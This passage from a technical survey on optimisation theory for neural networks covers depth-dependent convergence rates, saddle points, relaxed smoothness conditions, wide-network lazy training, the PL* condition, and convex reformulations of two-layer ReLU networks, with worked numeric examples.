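1. Each update lowers F by at least η_t‖∇F(W_t)‖²/(2D).
2. F cannot fall below zero, so the sum of η_t‖∇F(W_t)‖² over all steps is at most 2D·F(W₀).
3. The smallest squared gradient length is therefore at most 2D·F(W₀) divided by the sum of the step sizes.

The proof must still show that the steps do not shrink too fast. Large weights force small steps, but small steps also slow the growth of the weights. Mu and Klabjan prove by induction that ‖W_T‖^(2D−2) grows no faster than T^((D−1)/D), so the smallest squared gradient length falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1/D). If the weights stay in a bounded region, a constant step size gives a rate of 1/T.

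Under this bound, halving the gradient length in a network with D layers takes 4^D times as many steps, which is 16 times for two layers and about a million times for ten. To test whether the effect is real, Mu and Klabjan trained networks of different depths on the CIFAR-10 image data set. The layers of each network shared one set of weights, so depth could grow without adding parameters. Deeper networks generally converged more slowly, and the eight-layer network was the slowest. They regard this as evidence that the dependence on depth is real for the broad class of models their proof covers, but leave open whether it holds for standard networks.

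The constants are far from practical. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), the formula gives a step size of about 0.000035. A step based on the curvature there, which is at most 0.27, would be about 3.7, some 100,000 times larger. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan keep the dependence on the weights and the loss but replace C with a tuned number. This schedule trained faster and more stably than constant learning rates of comparable size. The theorem doesn't cover the small batches or the many-class cross-entropy used in these runs.

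The unbounded curvature is harder to handle for SGD. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, 2026) study deep networks without activation functions, trained with squared error. They add a penalty proportional to the length of the weights raised to a power of at least 2D, much steeper than ordinary weight decay, whose power is 2. If the step sizes shrink suitably, the weights then stay bounded with probability 1 and converge to the set of points where the gradient is zero. They describe the convergence of SGD on these networks without the penalty as an open problem.

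### A small gradient with a large loss

For a convex objective, a small gradient implies a small loss, because the subgradient inequality gives

F(W) − F(U) ≤ ‖∇F(W)‖ · ‖W − U‖.

If the loss is convex in the weights, a gradient of length 0.01 at distance 10 from U means the loss is at most 0.1 above the loss at U. In the two-weight network, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, but the loss is 0.675 above the loss at (2, 2). The theorem of Mu and Klabjan holds for a run that ends at (0, 0).

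Some runs end at (0, 0). From (1, −1), every small step keeps w₁ = −w₂ and shrinks both weights towards zero, so the loss falls from 1.313 to 0.693 and stops improving. This point is a saddle, where the objective curves down in one direction and up in another, so a run from a slightly different start escapes. From (1, −0.99) with step size 0.1, gradient descent approaches the saddle and then leaves it, ending up near (0.5, 0.5) after about 90 steps.

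Such points in smaller networks carry over to larger ones. Suppose a network's gradient is zero, and we replace one hidden unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights and split its outgoing weight in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. The output does not change. The gradient for each copy's incoming weights is λ or 1 − λ times the old gradient, so it is still zero, as is the gradient for the outgoing weights. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which the widened network is at a saddle, with points of lower loss arbitrarily close by. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) finds a family of saddles in a two-unit network that learns to imitate two target units. From these saddles, moving the two learning units towards different targets lowers the loss.

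Experiments give conflicting evidence on how much saddles matter, and the learning rate may explain part of the conflict. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) trained a linear model, written as a product of weight matrices, on handwritten digits, and SGD had no apparent difficulty leaving the saddle near the origin. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) trained a network with one hidden unit and two weights. The loss ended close to its minimum of 2.25 with small learning rates, but SGD always converged to a saddle with loss 2.5 over a wide range of large learning rates.

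When z = w₁w₂x, SGD can converge to a saddle that full gradient descent leaves. Suppose the data are x = 1.8 with label +1 and x = 1.4 with label −1, and the step size is 1. Near (0, 0), a step on the positive example multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 1.9, and a step on the negative example multiplies it by 0.3. The average factor is 1.1, so full gradient descent moves away from the saddle. But one step of each kind multiplies the sum by 0.57, so the sum shrinks over time under SGD. The difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks too, since its factors are 0.1 and 1.7, which multiply to 0.17.

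The weights can also grow without bound during training while the loss flattens out. In the weight-sharing experiment, the two-layer network was an exception to the trend, because its loss fell quickly and then levelled off above the losses of the deeper networks. When Mu and Klabjan extended the run from 100 to 1,000 passes over the data, the weights kept growing even though the loss had apparently settled.

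Under stronger assumptions, a zero gradient does imply the lowest possible loss. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, considers squared error and networks built from smooth parts, including transformers. If the derivatives of all the outputs on all the training examples are linearly independent, the gradient in the weights is zero only where the loss has zero slope in every output, which means the squared error is zero on every example. The same argument works for any loss that is convex in the output z, since z minimises the loss on an example if the slope in z is zero. In the two-weight network, the derivative vector (w₂, w₁) is zero only at (0, 0), so this is the only point with a zero gradient.

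Wang proves that, under an additional local condition, gradient descent from almost every starting point approaches a point with zero gradient, and that every such point is a global minimum except within a set of weights with zero volume. The theorem requires one layer to have more units than the number of examples times the data dimension. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is over 153 million units. The theorem also gives no fixed convergence rate, because the factor by which each step reduces the loss may approach 1.

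### Smoothness conditions that depend on the gradient or the loss

Many papers on non-convex training replace β-smoothness with (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient:

‖∇²F(W)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁·‖∇F(W)‖.

Zhang and colleagues explained why gradient clipping speeds up training by proposing a condition under which the curvature of the loss can be large only where the gradient is large. Under this condition, shortening the steps where the gradient is large is enough to keep training stable.

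Networks with hidden layers can violate this condition. Patel and Varner (2024) prove in *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* that no choice of constants satisfies it for the logistic loss of a product of four weights, even if the gradient length is raised to an arbitrary power. The same happens in the two-weight network at the points (1/n, n·log n), where the output is log n. Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, the gradient length grows from 2.1 to 6.9, while the curvature grows from about 44 to about 47,600. Patel and Varner extend the result to deep linear networks and recommend that authors verify such a condition for their own models before assuming it.

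Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, show that the condition also fails for simple two-layer networks with weight decay. They propose to bound the curvature by the loss instead:

‖∇²F(W)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁·(F(W) − F*),

where F* is the lowest value of the objective. Without weight decay, the two-weight network violates this condition too, because its loss at (1/n, n·log n) approaches zero as the curvature grows. With weight decay, such extreme weights carry a large penalty. For λ = 0.001 and n = 1,000 the penalty is about 23,900, so a bound proportional to the objective can cover the curvature of 47,600. Alimisis and colleagues prove the condition for two-layer networks with smooth activations, cross-entropy and weight decay, using the fact that the objective limits the length of the weights.

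Their condition has two practical advantages. If several functions satisfy it, so does their sum, which matters because F is an average over examples. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness lacks this property. Their condition also allows larger steps as the loss falls, which would justify warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate at the start of training. Under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, the early steps should often shrink, because the gradient tends to grow at first.

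Other versions hold for narrower classes of networks. *Convergence Analysis of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Descent under Relaxed Assumptions* (2026) uses two-layer networks whose gradient and curvature are both at most a constant times the loss. The activation function's slope must stay above a fixed positive number, which rules out ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

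## Very wide networks and an approximate guarantee

For a network with hidden layers, the subgradient inequality holds only with an extra term, which grows with the network's curvature and with the squared distance to the comparison weights. In a very wide network, the curvature is so small that training can reach a low loss before this term becomes large. The weights then stay close to their random starting values, and the output is almost a linear function of them. Theorists call this the near-linear regime, or lazy training. In this regime, the convergence proof for convex objectives still works, with a small extra error.

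### Why a wide network is nearly linear

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output:

f(x; W) = (1/√m) · [a₁·σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + a_m·σ(⟨w_m, x⟩)]

Here σ is the activation function, each output weight a_j stays at +1 or −1, and training changes only the hidden weights w_j. All inputs have length 1.

Suppose training moves the weights by a total distance r, spread evenly over the m units, so that each w_j moves by r/√m. Because of the factor 1/√m in front, one unit can change the output by about r/m, and all m units together can change it by about r, whatever the width. The curvature of σ has a much smaller effect when m is large. For one unit, this effect is proportional to the squared movement, r²/m, so multiplying by 1/√m and summing over the m units gives a total of order r²/√m.

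More exactly, if |σ″| is at most S, the output at any weights a distance r away differs from its linear approximation by at most

e = S·r²/(2√m).

Softplus, log(1 + exp(u)), is a smooth approximation of ReLU with S = ¼. For r = 10, the linearisation error e is at most 0.1 with 15,625 units and at most 0.05 with 62,500.

ReLU units have no second derivative at the kink, so they need a different argument. A ReLU unit is exactly linear in its weights until ⟨w_j, x⟩ changes sign. If the starting weights are standard normal, about 0.8·τ·m of the units lie within a small distance τ of the kink for a given input. In the worst case, all the movement goes into these units. Moving about τm units by τ each gives a total squared distance of about τ³m. If the weights move a total distance r, τ is therefore of order (r²/m)^(1/3), and about r^(2/3)·m^(2/3) units switch. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,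 their combined effect on the output is at most of order r^(4/3)/m^(1/6).

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, prove a bound of the same form for ReLU networks with D layers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is D^(8/3)·r^(4/3)/m^(1/6), where m is the width. With D and r fixed, halving this error takes 64 times the width, compared with four times for a network with one smooth hidden layer.

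### From nearly linear to almost convex

Let W be the current weights and U the comparison weights, and suppose that on every training input

|f(x; U) − f(x; W) − ⟨∇f(x; W), U − W⟩| ≤ e.

Since the loss is convex in the output, its value at f(x; U) is at least its value at f(x; W) plus the slope ℓ′ times the difference between the two outputs. Now replace that difference with its linear approximation. This costs at most L·e, because the slope is at most L. By the chain rule, ℓ′·∇f is the gradient of the loss in the weights, so averaging over the examples gives

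F(U) ≥ F(W) + ⟨∇F(W), U − W⟩ − L·e.

This is the subgradient inequality with an error of L·e, and an objective that satisfies it is almost convex. The inequality follows from the loss being convex in the output for each label, and the Lipschitz bound turns an error in the output into an error in the loss. With several logits, L must be the Lipschitz constant with respect to the norm used to measure e.

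In the subgradient proof, only the line that uses convexity changes. The squared distance to U now satisfies

‖W_{t+1} − U‖² ≤ ‖W_t − U‖² − 2η·(F(W_t) − F(U) − L·e) + η²G²,

and summing over T steps with η = R/(G√T) gives

average of F(W_t) ≤ F(U) + RG/√T + L·e.

The extra error does not build up over the steps because the proof averages over them. The best iterate satisfies the same bound. The average iterate has an error of up to 2L·e because bounding its loss uses convexity a second time.

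The inequality also implies that the weights stay near their starting point. While F(W_t) exceeds F(U) + L·e + ηG²/2, each step brings the weights closer to U. They therefore stay within R of U, and so within 2R of the start, until the loss falls to that level. Once it does, the best iterate satisfies the guarantee.

The proof also needs a bound G on the gradient, which is at most L·b, where b is the maximum length of ∇f(x; W). In the network above, b is at most 1 for softplus and ReLU for any weights, because their slopes never exceed 1 and the output weights stay fixed. In deep networks, b can grow quickly with the depth D, and earlier proofs allowed for exponential growth. Li and colleagues show that near a random start, the output changes by at most about D² times the distance the weights move, up to logarithmic factors.

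For a softplus network with logistic loss, L and G are at most 1. If R = 10, then 10,000 steps and 15,625 hidden units guarantee a loss of at most F(U) + 0.2.

This is useful only if some U with low loss lies near the start. For classification, the usual assumption is a margin γ: there is a direction V of length 1 in weight space with

y·⟨∇f(x; W₀), V⟩ ≥ γ for every training example,

where W₀ is the random start. Moving a distance R along V raises the margin yz of every example by at least Rγ − e. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, show that in a wide enough network R = (2C + log(1/ε))/γ gives a loss of at most ε, where C is the largest output size at the start. With C = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to R = 66.

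### Theorems that use almost convexity

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, carry out this argument for ReLU networks of any depth. SGD trains all the layers and uses each of the n examples once. Their proof is for logistic loss, but they write that the results hold for most convex Lipschitz losses, including hinge loss. With high probability over the random initial weights, the average loss along the run is at most 3ε above that of any weights in a small ball around the initial weights. The number of steps n grows as 1/ε², and the required width grows as 1/ε¹⁴, or n⁷.

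The exponent 14 comes from a bound on how far the weights can move during training. Cao and Gu scale the output so that gradients have length of order √m, and they take about 1/ε² steps of size ε/m, so the weights move a distance of at most order 1/(ε√m). Their almost-convexity result, with error ε, holds within a distance of order m^(−3/8)·ε^(3/4) from the starting weights. The bound guarantees that the weights stay within that distance only if m is at least of order 1/ε¹⁴.

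For n = 50,000, n⁷ is about 8 × 10³². The weight matrix between two hidden layers of that width would have about 6 × 10⁶⁵ entries, and doubling the data set would multiply the width by 128. The theorem shows that some polynomial width is enough, but it does not cover any network that could be built. Cao and Gu call weakening the width condition an important goal for future work.

The two-layer theorem that Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved in 2018 removes the width's dependence on n, the number of examples, by choosing U differently. They compare the trained network with a much smaller target network that has p smooth hidden units and k outputs. With high probability, a small change to the random weights of a wide ReLU network makes it approximate the target. SGD on the hidden weights then comes within ε of the target's expected loss, on average over the run, in a number of steps proportional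 to k³p²/ε². The width depends on 1/ε and on the complexity of the target's activation function.

The complexity can be enormous even for simple functions, because it is a weighted sum of the coefficients in the function's power series and the weights include powers of a large constant. The paper gives 10⁴ as an example of that constant. With this value, the sum for the sine function exceeds 10⁴³⁴², and the required width is polynomial in this sum.

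### Errors that shrink with the loss

In the argument so far, the error L·e does not depend on the loss, so a more ambitious target requires a wider network. Logistic loss allows a better argument because its slope is never larger than its value: 1 − p ≤ −log p for every probability p. The cost of linearising is then at most e·ℓ on each example, and

⟨∇F(W), W − U⟩ ≥ (1 − e)·F(W) − F(U).

An error of e = ¼ is now small enough for any target. The gradient shrinks with the loss too, since ‖∇F(W)‖² ≤ b²·F(W). With e ≤ ¼ and a step size of at most 1/(2b²), the subgradient proof gives

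average of F(W_t) ≤ 2F(U) + R²/(ηT).

The last term falls as 1/T rather than 1/√T. With R = 10, b = 1 and η = ½, it reaches 0.1 after 2,000 steps. In the softplus network, e is at most ¼ if m is at least R⁴/4. This is 2,500 units for R = 10 and about 4.8 million for R = 66.

This improvement does not apply to the hinge loss. At yz = 0.99, its value is 0.01 but its slope still has size 1. A loss can therefore satisfy the per-label assumption but not the stronger condition that these narrower widths rely on.

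Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, used this property of logistic loss to reduce the dependence on n from polynomial to logarithmic. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on the hidden weights and define the margin γ in the limit of infinite width. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the average training loss is at most ε after 2λ²/(ηε) steps of any size η ≤ 1, provided that

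m ≥ 4096·λ²/γ⁶, where λ = (4/γ)·(√(2·ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)).

For n = 50,000, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, this requires about 6 × 10¹⁴ units. Even for γ = ½, the largest margin the definition allows, the requirement is 1.5 billion units. Doubling the number of examples increases the required width by only about 2.5% if γ stays the same.

However, the margin γ can shrink as the data set grows. Ji and Telgarsky show that if the labels are random, the margin for n examples is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9. For 50,000 examples this bound is 0.001, and the formula then requires at least 6 × 10³⁰ units. When inputs and labels are strongly related, the margin shrinks much more slowly. In the synthetic noisy 2-XOR task, for example, only two of the d input coordinates determine the label, and the margin is at least 1/(60d) even though the data set can contain up to 2^d examples.

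Taheri and Thrampoulidis generalize the improved argument for two-layer networks with smooth activations, which do not include ReLU. They call an objective self-bounded weakly convex if, for some constant κ, its curvature in every direction is at least −κ·F(W). In their setting, κ = S/√m for inputs of length 1. Any negative curvature is proportional to the slope of the loss, which is no larger than the loss, so the objective becomes closer to convex as training reduces the loss.

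For inputs of length 1, the theorem requires a width of at least 324·S²·R⁴, which is 202,500 units for softplus and R = 10. At that width, κ is about 0.00056. If U has a loss of at most 0.04, gradient descent with step size 1 reaches a loss of at most 0.18 after 2,500 steps. This bound applies to the last iterate because the loss falls at every step.

The proof also requires the objective to stay small between the current weights and U. Along the line between two weight vectors at distance r, the loss is at most 1/(1 − κr²/2) times the larger of the two endpoint losses. The proof shows that the weights stay within 3R of U. For R = 10, r is therefore at most 30 and the factor at most 1.33. A large width m keeps the factor from growing too large, because κ shrinks as 1/√m.

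In October 2025, Li and colleagues extended the improved argument to deep ReLU networks with logistic loss. The linearisation error is D^(8/3)·R^(4/3)/m^(1/6), and it only needs to be constant, so the width m must be of order D¹⁶·R⁸. Since R is of order 1/γ up to logarithms, the required width is of order D¹⁶/γ⁸, and the training loss falls as 1/(γ²T). Earlier work by Chen and colleagues needed a width of order D²²/γ⁸ for the same rate.

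With ten layers and γ = 0.1, D¹⁶/γ⁸ is 10²⁴, before constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues report that a 2025 theorem for deep networks with smooth activations requires 1/γ^(6D+4), which is 10⁶⁴ here. Their own bound on the loss on new data needs an additional factor of n³·d, where d is the input dimension. This factor is about 4 × 10¹⁷ for CIFAR-10.

Their experiments suggest that the true requirements are far lower. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with only 128 hidden units on noisy 2-XOR data, and the test error scaled with the sample size and the dimension as their theorem predicts. By comparison, for d = 6 the known lower bound on the margin is 1/360, so the factor 1/γ⁸ could be as large as 3 × 10²⁰.

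The table leaves out constants and logarithms. In every row except Cao and Gu's, the output weights stay fixed.

| Theorem | Network | Loss | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018 | two layers, ReLU | convex and Lipschitz | polynomial in 1/ε and in the target's complexity |
| Cao and Gu, 2019 | any depth, ReLU | most convex Lipschitz losses | n⁷ |
| Ji and Telgarsky, 2019 | two layers, ReLU | logistic | 1/γ⁸ |
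| Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2023 | two layers, smooth | logistic and similar | 1/γ⁴ |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | any depth, ReLU | logistic | D¹⁶/γ⁸ |

### Curved valleys and the PL* condition

*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) argues that convexity is the wrong framework for networks with more weights than training constraints, even close to a minimum. In such networks, the weights that fit the data exactly usually form a continuous, curved set. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which cannot curve in this way, so the objective is not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution. *Fit without fear* (2021) presents this as one of the key lessons of deep learning for optimization.

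For example, when the two-weight network z = w₁w₂ is fitted to the label 1 with half the squared error, every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909). Their midpoint, (1.05, 0.955), gives an output of 1.0023 and therefore has a positive loss. The midpoint of any two distinct points on the curve also has a positive loss, however close together they are, so the objective is not convex anywhere near the curve.

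The objection is correct, but it does not affect the theorems above, because none of them claims exact convexity. The loss at that midpoint is 0.0000026, well within the error an almost-convex proof allows. The proofs also need the inequality to hold only between the weights that training visits and one fixed U.

Liu and colleagues replace convexity with a condition they call PL*, a variant of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A non-negative objective satisfies it in a region if, for some μ > 0,

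½·‖∇F(W)‖² ≥ μ·F(W) for all W in the region.

The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so training cannot stop at a point with positive loss inside the region. If the objective is also β-smooth, each gradient step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least a fraction μ/β of its current value. If μ/β = 0.001, reducing the loss by a factor of 100 takes at most about 4,600 steps, and reducing it by another factor of 100 takes at most about 4,600 more. Under a 1/T bound, where T is the number of steps, guaranteeing each further reduction by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many steps in total.

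In the two-weight example, ½·‖∇F‖² equals (w₁² + w₂²)·F, so PL* holds with μ = 1 wherever w₁² + w₂² is at least 1, even though the valley is curved. PL* fails at the saddle at (0, 0).

For squared error with many examples, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel replaces w₁² + w₂². This kernel is the matrix of inner products between the output gradients ∇f(x; W) for all pairs of training examples. In a wide network, it is usually positive definite at the random starting weights. It changes little near them because the network's curvature is of order 1/√m. Liu and colleagues use these facts to prove that gradient descent converges exponentially fast to a solution at a distance of order 1/μ from the start. Their theorem requires a width that grows as n/μ^(6H+2) for H hidden layers, times a factor that depends on the smallest eigenvalue at the start.

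This proof for wide networks therefore relies on the near-linear regime too, but PL* can also hold outside it. If a wide network ends in a non-linear function such as a sigmoid, its output is generally not close to linear in the weights. Squared error after a sigmoid is also not convex in the raw output, so the almost-convex argument fails for two reasons. PL* still holds if the slope of the final function stays above some positive constant at the outputs that occur.

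PL*, however, is unsuited to the losses that the almost-convex argument handles best. Taheri and Thrampoulidis point out that models trained with logistic loss on separable data fail the original Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, even if the model is linear. With one weight and margin yz = 5, for example, the logistic loss is 0.0067 and the squared gradient is 0.000045, which is 0.0067 times the loss. This ratio shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, so no fixed μ > 0 satisfies the condition.

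To hold for every set of labels, PL* also requires at least as many weights as constraints, which means 50 million weights for 50,000 examples and 1,000 outputs. Even with more weights than that, the smallest eigenvalue can be tiny. Li and colleagues cite one result showing that it tends to zero as the data set grows, and another showing that the margin assumption is weaker than assuming a positive eigenvalue. For very large data sets, Liu and colleagues propose a relaxed condition that has to hold only while the loss is above a threshold.

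### Features that stay as they started

A more serious objection concerns what the network learns. In the near-linear regime, the output is approximately

f(x; W₀) + ⟨∇f(x; W₀), W − W₀⟩.

This is a linear model whose feature vector for the input x is ∇f(x; W₀). The random initialization determines these features, and training only adjusts their coefficients, much like training only the last layer of a network while the others stay frozen. The hidden layers barely adapt to the data, so almost no feature learning occurs.

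In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, the hidden layer changes very little. At the width the theorem requires, each unit's weights move by at most γ²/16, and γ is at most ½, so they move by at most 1/64. By comparison, a unit's starting weights have a length of about 55 for an input of 3,072 numbers.

Networks covered by Taheri and Thrampoulidis's theorem are still close to linear, although they write that they obtain their results without this kind of linear approximation because their proof works with the curvature of the objective. By the bound S·r²/(2√m), a network that satisfies their width condition is linear to within ¼ between U and any weights that training visits, while the margins can grow by Rγ, which has no fixed limit.

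Experiments show that linearised networks perform worse than ordinary ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 96% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet, a standard image classifier, and 77% for a linearised network of infinite width. Part of this gap may come from differences in architecture. They also compared several training methods on a synthetic regression task with four inputs, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for each. Training the hidden layers worked better than training a linearised network or only the last layer.

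The near-linear theorems still hold despite the gap. They show that training can reach a low loss under their conditions, but not why ordinary networks do better than linearised ones. A network that learns features leaves the region where e is small, so the bound F(U) + RG/√T + L·e gives little information about it.

The three-layer theorem in the same paper by Allen-Zhu and colleagues goes further. So many units switch between active and inactive during training, up to m^0.999 of the m units in the second hidden layer, that the linear approximation breaks down. Replacing the final activation pattern with the one from the random start would make the output meaningless. The proof instead uses a quadratic approximation of the network and shows that training does not get stuck at saddles, because some direction lowers the loss wherever it is still too high.

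The result is weaker in some ways. With probability at least 99%, the expected loss is at most 1 + c times that of the best target network, plus a small error, where the user can choose the constant c up to ¼. Unlike ordinary SGD, the algorithm adds random noise to the weights, flips signs at random, and uses weight decay and an extra penalty that spreads the weights over the units. The theorem still assumes that the loss is convex and Lipschitz for every label, so this assumption remains useful even when the loss is no longer almost convex in the weights.

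The near-linear argument also requires a minimum width. On noisy 2-XOR data, Ji and Telgarsky consider four examples that differ only in the two relevant coordinates. If the network has at most √(d − 2)/4 hidden units (10 when d = 1,602), then with probability ½ no linear combination of the starting features classifies all four correctly. Gradient descent might still solve the task by changing the features, but proving this would require going beyond the near-linear regime.

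## Rewriting the network so that training is convex

In the near-linear argument, the variables are still the weights, and the convexity inequality holds up to a small error. Another approach keeps the convex loss but describes the network with different variables that make the objective exactly convex. The resulting problem has either infinitely many variables or a finite number that can be enormous.

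### A network as a distribution over neurons

Write a network with one hidden layer as an average over its m units:

f(x) = (1/m) · [a₁·σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + a_m·σ(⟨w_m, x⟩)]

Training may change both the output weights a_j and the hidden weights w_j. Reordering the units doesn't change the network's output, so the output depends only on the share of units with each pair of weights (a, w). These shares form a distribution μ, and the output f(x; μ) is the average of a·σ(⟨w, x⟩) under μ. This formula also makes sense when μ is spread over infinitely many units.

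The output is linear in μ. If a share α of the units follows μ and the rest follow ν, the output is α·f(x; μ) + (1−α)·f(x; ν). If the loss is convex in the output, the mixture's loss is at most the same weighted average of the two losses. The training objective is therefore convex in μ, and the proof uses only the convexity of the loss.

Suppose that, on an example with label +1, unit A outputs 4 and unit B outputs −2. With logistic loss, a network made only of copies of A has a loss of 0.018, and one made only of copies of B has a loss of 2.127. A network with equal numbers of both outputs their average, 1, and has a loss of 0.313, which is below the average of the two losses, 1.073. Mixing also avoids the problem in the two-weight counterexample, because a network that contains both good units, (2, 2) and (−2, −2), still outputs 4.

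Gradient descent, however, does not mix networks in this way. It moves each unit a short distance at each step and cannot transfer a share of the units to a distant point. If every two-weight unit starts at (0, 0), none of them moves, even though giving a small share s of the units the weights (2, 2) would lower the loss by about 2s. Convexity in the distribution therefore does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum.

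### Gradient descent on infinitely many neurons

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, give conditions under which gradient descent reaches a global optimum. A distribution of units is optimal if adding a few units anywhere would not lower the objective. Gradient descent can stop under a weaker condition, when the objective is flat at the places where units already are. Chizat and Bach therefore spread the starting units so widely that, if the distribution is not yet optimal, some units can still move to lower the objective.

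For units like a·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩), whose contribution quadruples when all their weights double, the main theorem has these conditions:

- The loss is convex and differentiable, and its gradient is Lipschitz on bounded sets. Squared error and logistic loss qualify, but the hinge loss does not.
- Any penalty on the weights also quadruples when the weights double, as weight decay does.
- The starting units surround the origin, so that every continuous path from a small sphere around it to a larger one meets them. Units in every direction on a sphere satisfy this, but no finite number of units can.
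- Training converges to some limiting distribution.

Under these conditions and a technical regularity assumption, the limit is a global minimum. Chizat and Bach assume the convergence in the last condition and could not prove it in interesting cases. They also could not define the training dynamics for ReLU units in the usual weights because of ReLU's kink, so their theorem covers a version in which signed squares replace the hidden weights and each unit's output has a fixed sign. For sigmoid units, the initialization must be different, with every output weight at zero and the hidden weights covering the whole space.

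The theorem describes networks that learn features. With the factor 1/m instead of the 1/√m used for near-linear networks, moving each unit by 1/√m would barely change the output, so the units have to move distances that do not shrink as the width grows.

Chizat and Bach call their results non-quantitative. Their theorem does not bound the training time or the number of units, and it concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Their experiments suggest that modest widths can be enough. When a ReLU network with four hidden units generated the labels, training failed with 5 units and succeeded with 10 and 100.

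### One block of variables per activation pattern

For ReLU networks with weight decay, the problem over distributions reduces to a finite one. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, consider a two-layer network whose output is the sum of a_j·max(0, ⟨w_j, x⟩) over its units, with the penalty (λ/2)·(‖w_j‖² + a_j²) for each unit. Four observations lead to their convex program:

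1. A unit's activation pattern is the list of training examples on which it is active. While the pattern stays fixed, the unit's output on the training examples is linear in w_j.
2. The output depends on a_j and w_j only through their product. For a positive a_j, the single vector v = a_j·w_j can replace both, which removes the product that made the two-weight network non-convex. Units with negative a_j get their own vectors, which the program subtracts.
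3. Moving a factor from one layer to the other leaves v unchanged, and the penalty is smallest when ‖w_j‖ = |a_j|. A unit with ‖w_j‖ = 4 and a_j = 1 costs 8.5λ, but one with both equal to 2 costs 4λ. The smallest penalty is always λ‖v‖.
4. Units with the same pattern and the same output sign can merge, because the sum of their vectors has the same pattern and is never longer than their lengths combined. Merging (3, 0) and (0, 4) lowers the penalty from 7λ to 5λ without changing any output on the training set.

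One block of variables per pattern and sign is therefore enough. If v_i⁺ and v_i⁻ are the two blocks for pattern i, the program is to minimise

(1/n) · [ℓ(z₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(zₙ, yₙ)] + λ·Σ_i (‖v_i⁺‖ + ‖v_i⁻‖),

where z_k, the output on example k, is the sum of ⟨v_i⁺ − v_i⁻, x_k⟩ over the patterns i that include example k. Each block must respect its pattern, so its inner product with x_k must be at least 0 if the pattern includes example k and at most 0 if it does not.

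The outputs are linear in the blocks, the blocks' lengths are convex, and the constraints are linear, so the program is convex for any loss that is convex in the output. Pilanci and Ergen prove that its minimum equals that of the original training problem if the network has at least m* hidden units, where m* is the number of non-zero blocks in a solution to the convex program. There is always a solution with m* at most n + 1. Each non-zero block v in the solution gives one hidden unit with w = v/√‖v‖ and a = ±√‖v‖.

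The penalty sums the lengths of the weight blocks rather than their squared lengths. Such a group penalty tends to set whole blocks to exactly zero, so weight decay favours networks with few distinct units. For one-dimensional data, *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020) shows that the smallest-weight network that fits every example joins the points with straight lines.

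Pilanci and Ergen use duality for their proof. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, map networks directly to blocks and back. They illustrate the result with one unit, x = 1, y = 1 and λ = 1. The original objective is (1 − max(0, w)·a)² + ½(w² + a²). The convex objective is (1 − v)² + v with v ≥ 0, after dropping a block that is zero at the optimum. Both have a minimum of 0.75, which the original reaches at w = a = 0.707 and the convex one at v = 0.5. The original objective has zero gradient at w = a = 0, but the convex one has slope −1 at v = 0.

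### Counting the patterns

In a small example, the data are three points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, and the units have a bias term. Each unit is active on one side of a threshold, so it can be active on no points, on all three, on {1}, on {0, 1}, on {−1} or on {−1, 0}. It cannot be active on only the middle point or only the two outer points, so 6 of the 8 subsets are possible activation patterns. The bias counts as a second input that always equals 1, so each block has two numbers. With two blocks per pattern, the program has 6 · 2 · 2 = 24 variables.

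In general, if the matrix of training inputs has rank r, the number of patterns is at most

P = 2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Inputs in general position, meaning without special alignments, attain this number. For n = 3 and r = 2 it gives 2 · (1 + 2) = 6.

| Rank of the inputs, 100 examples | Activation patterns |
|---|---|
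| 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 9,902 |
| 5 | 7.9 million |
| 10 | 3.8 trillion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

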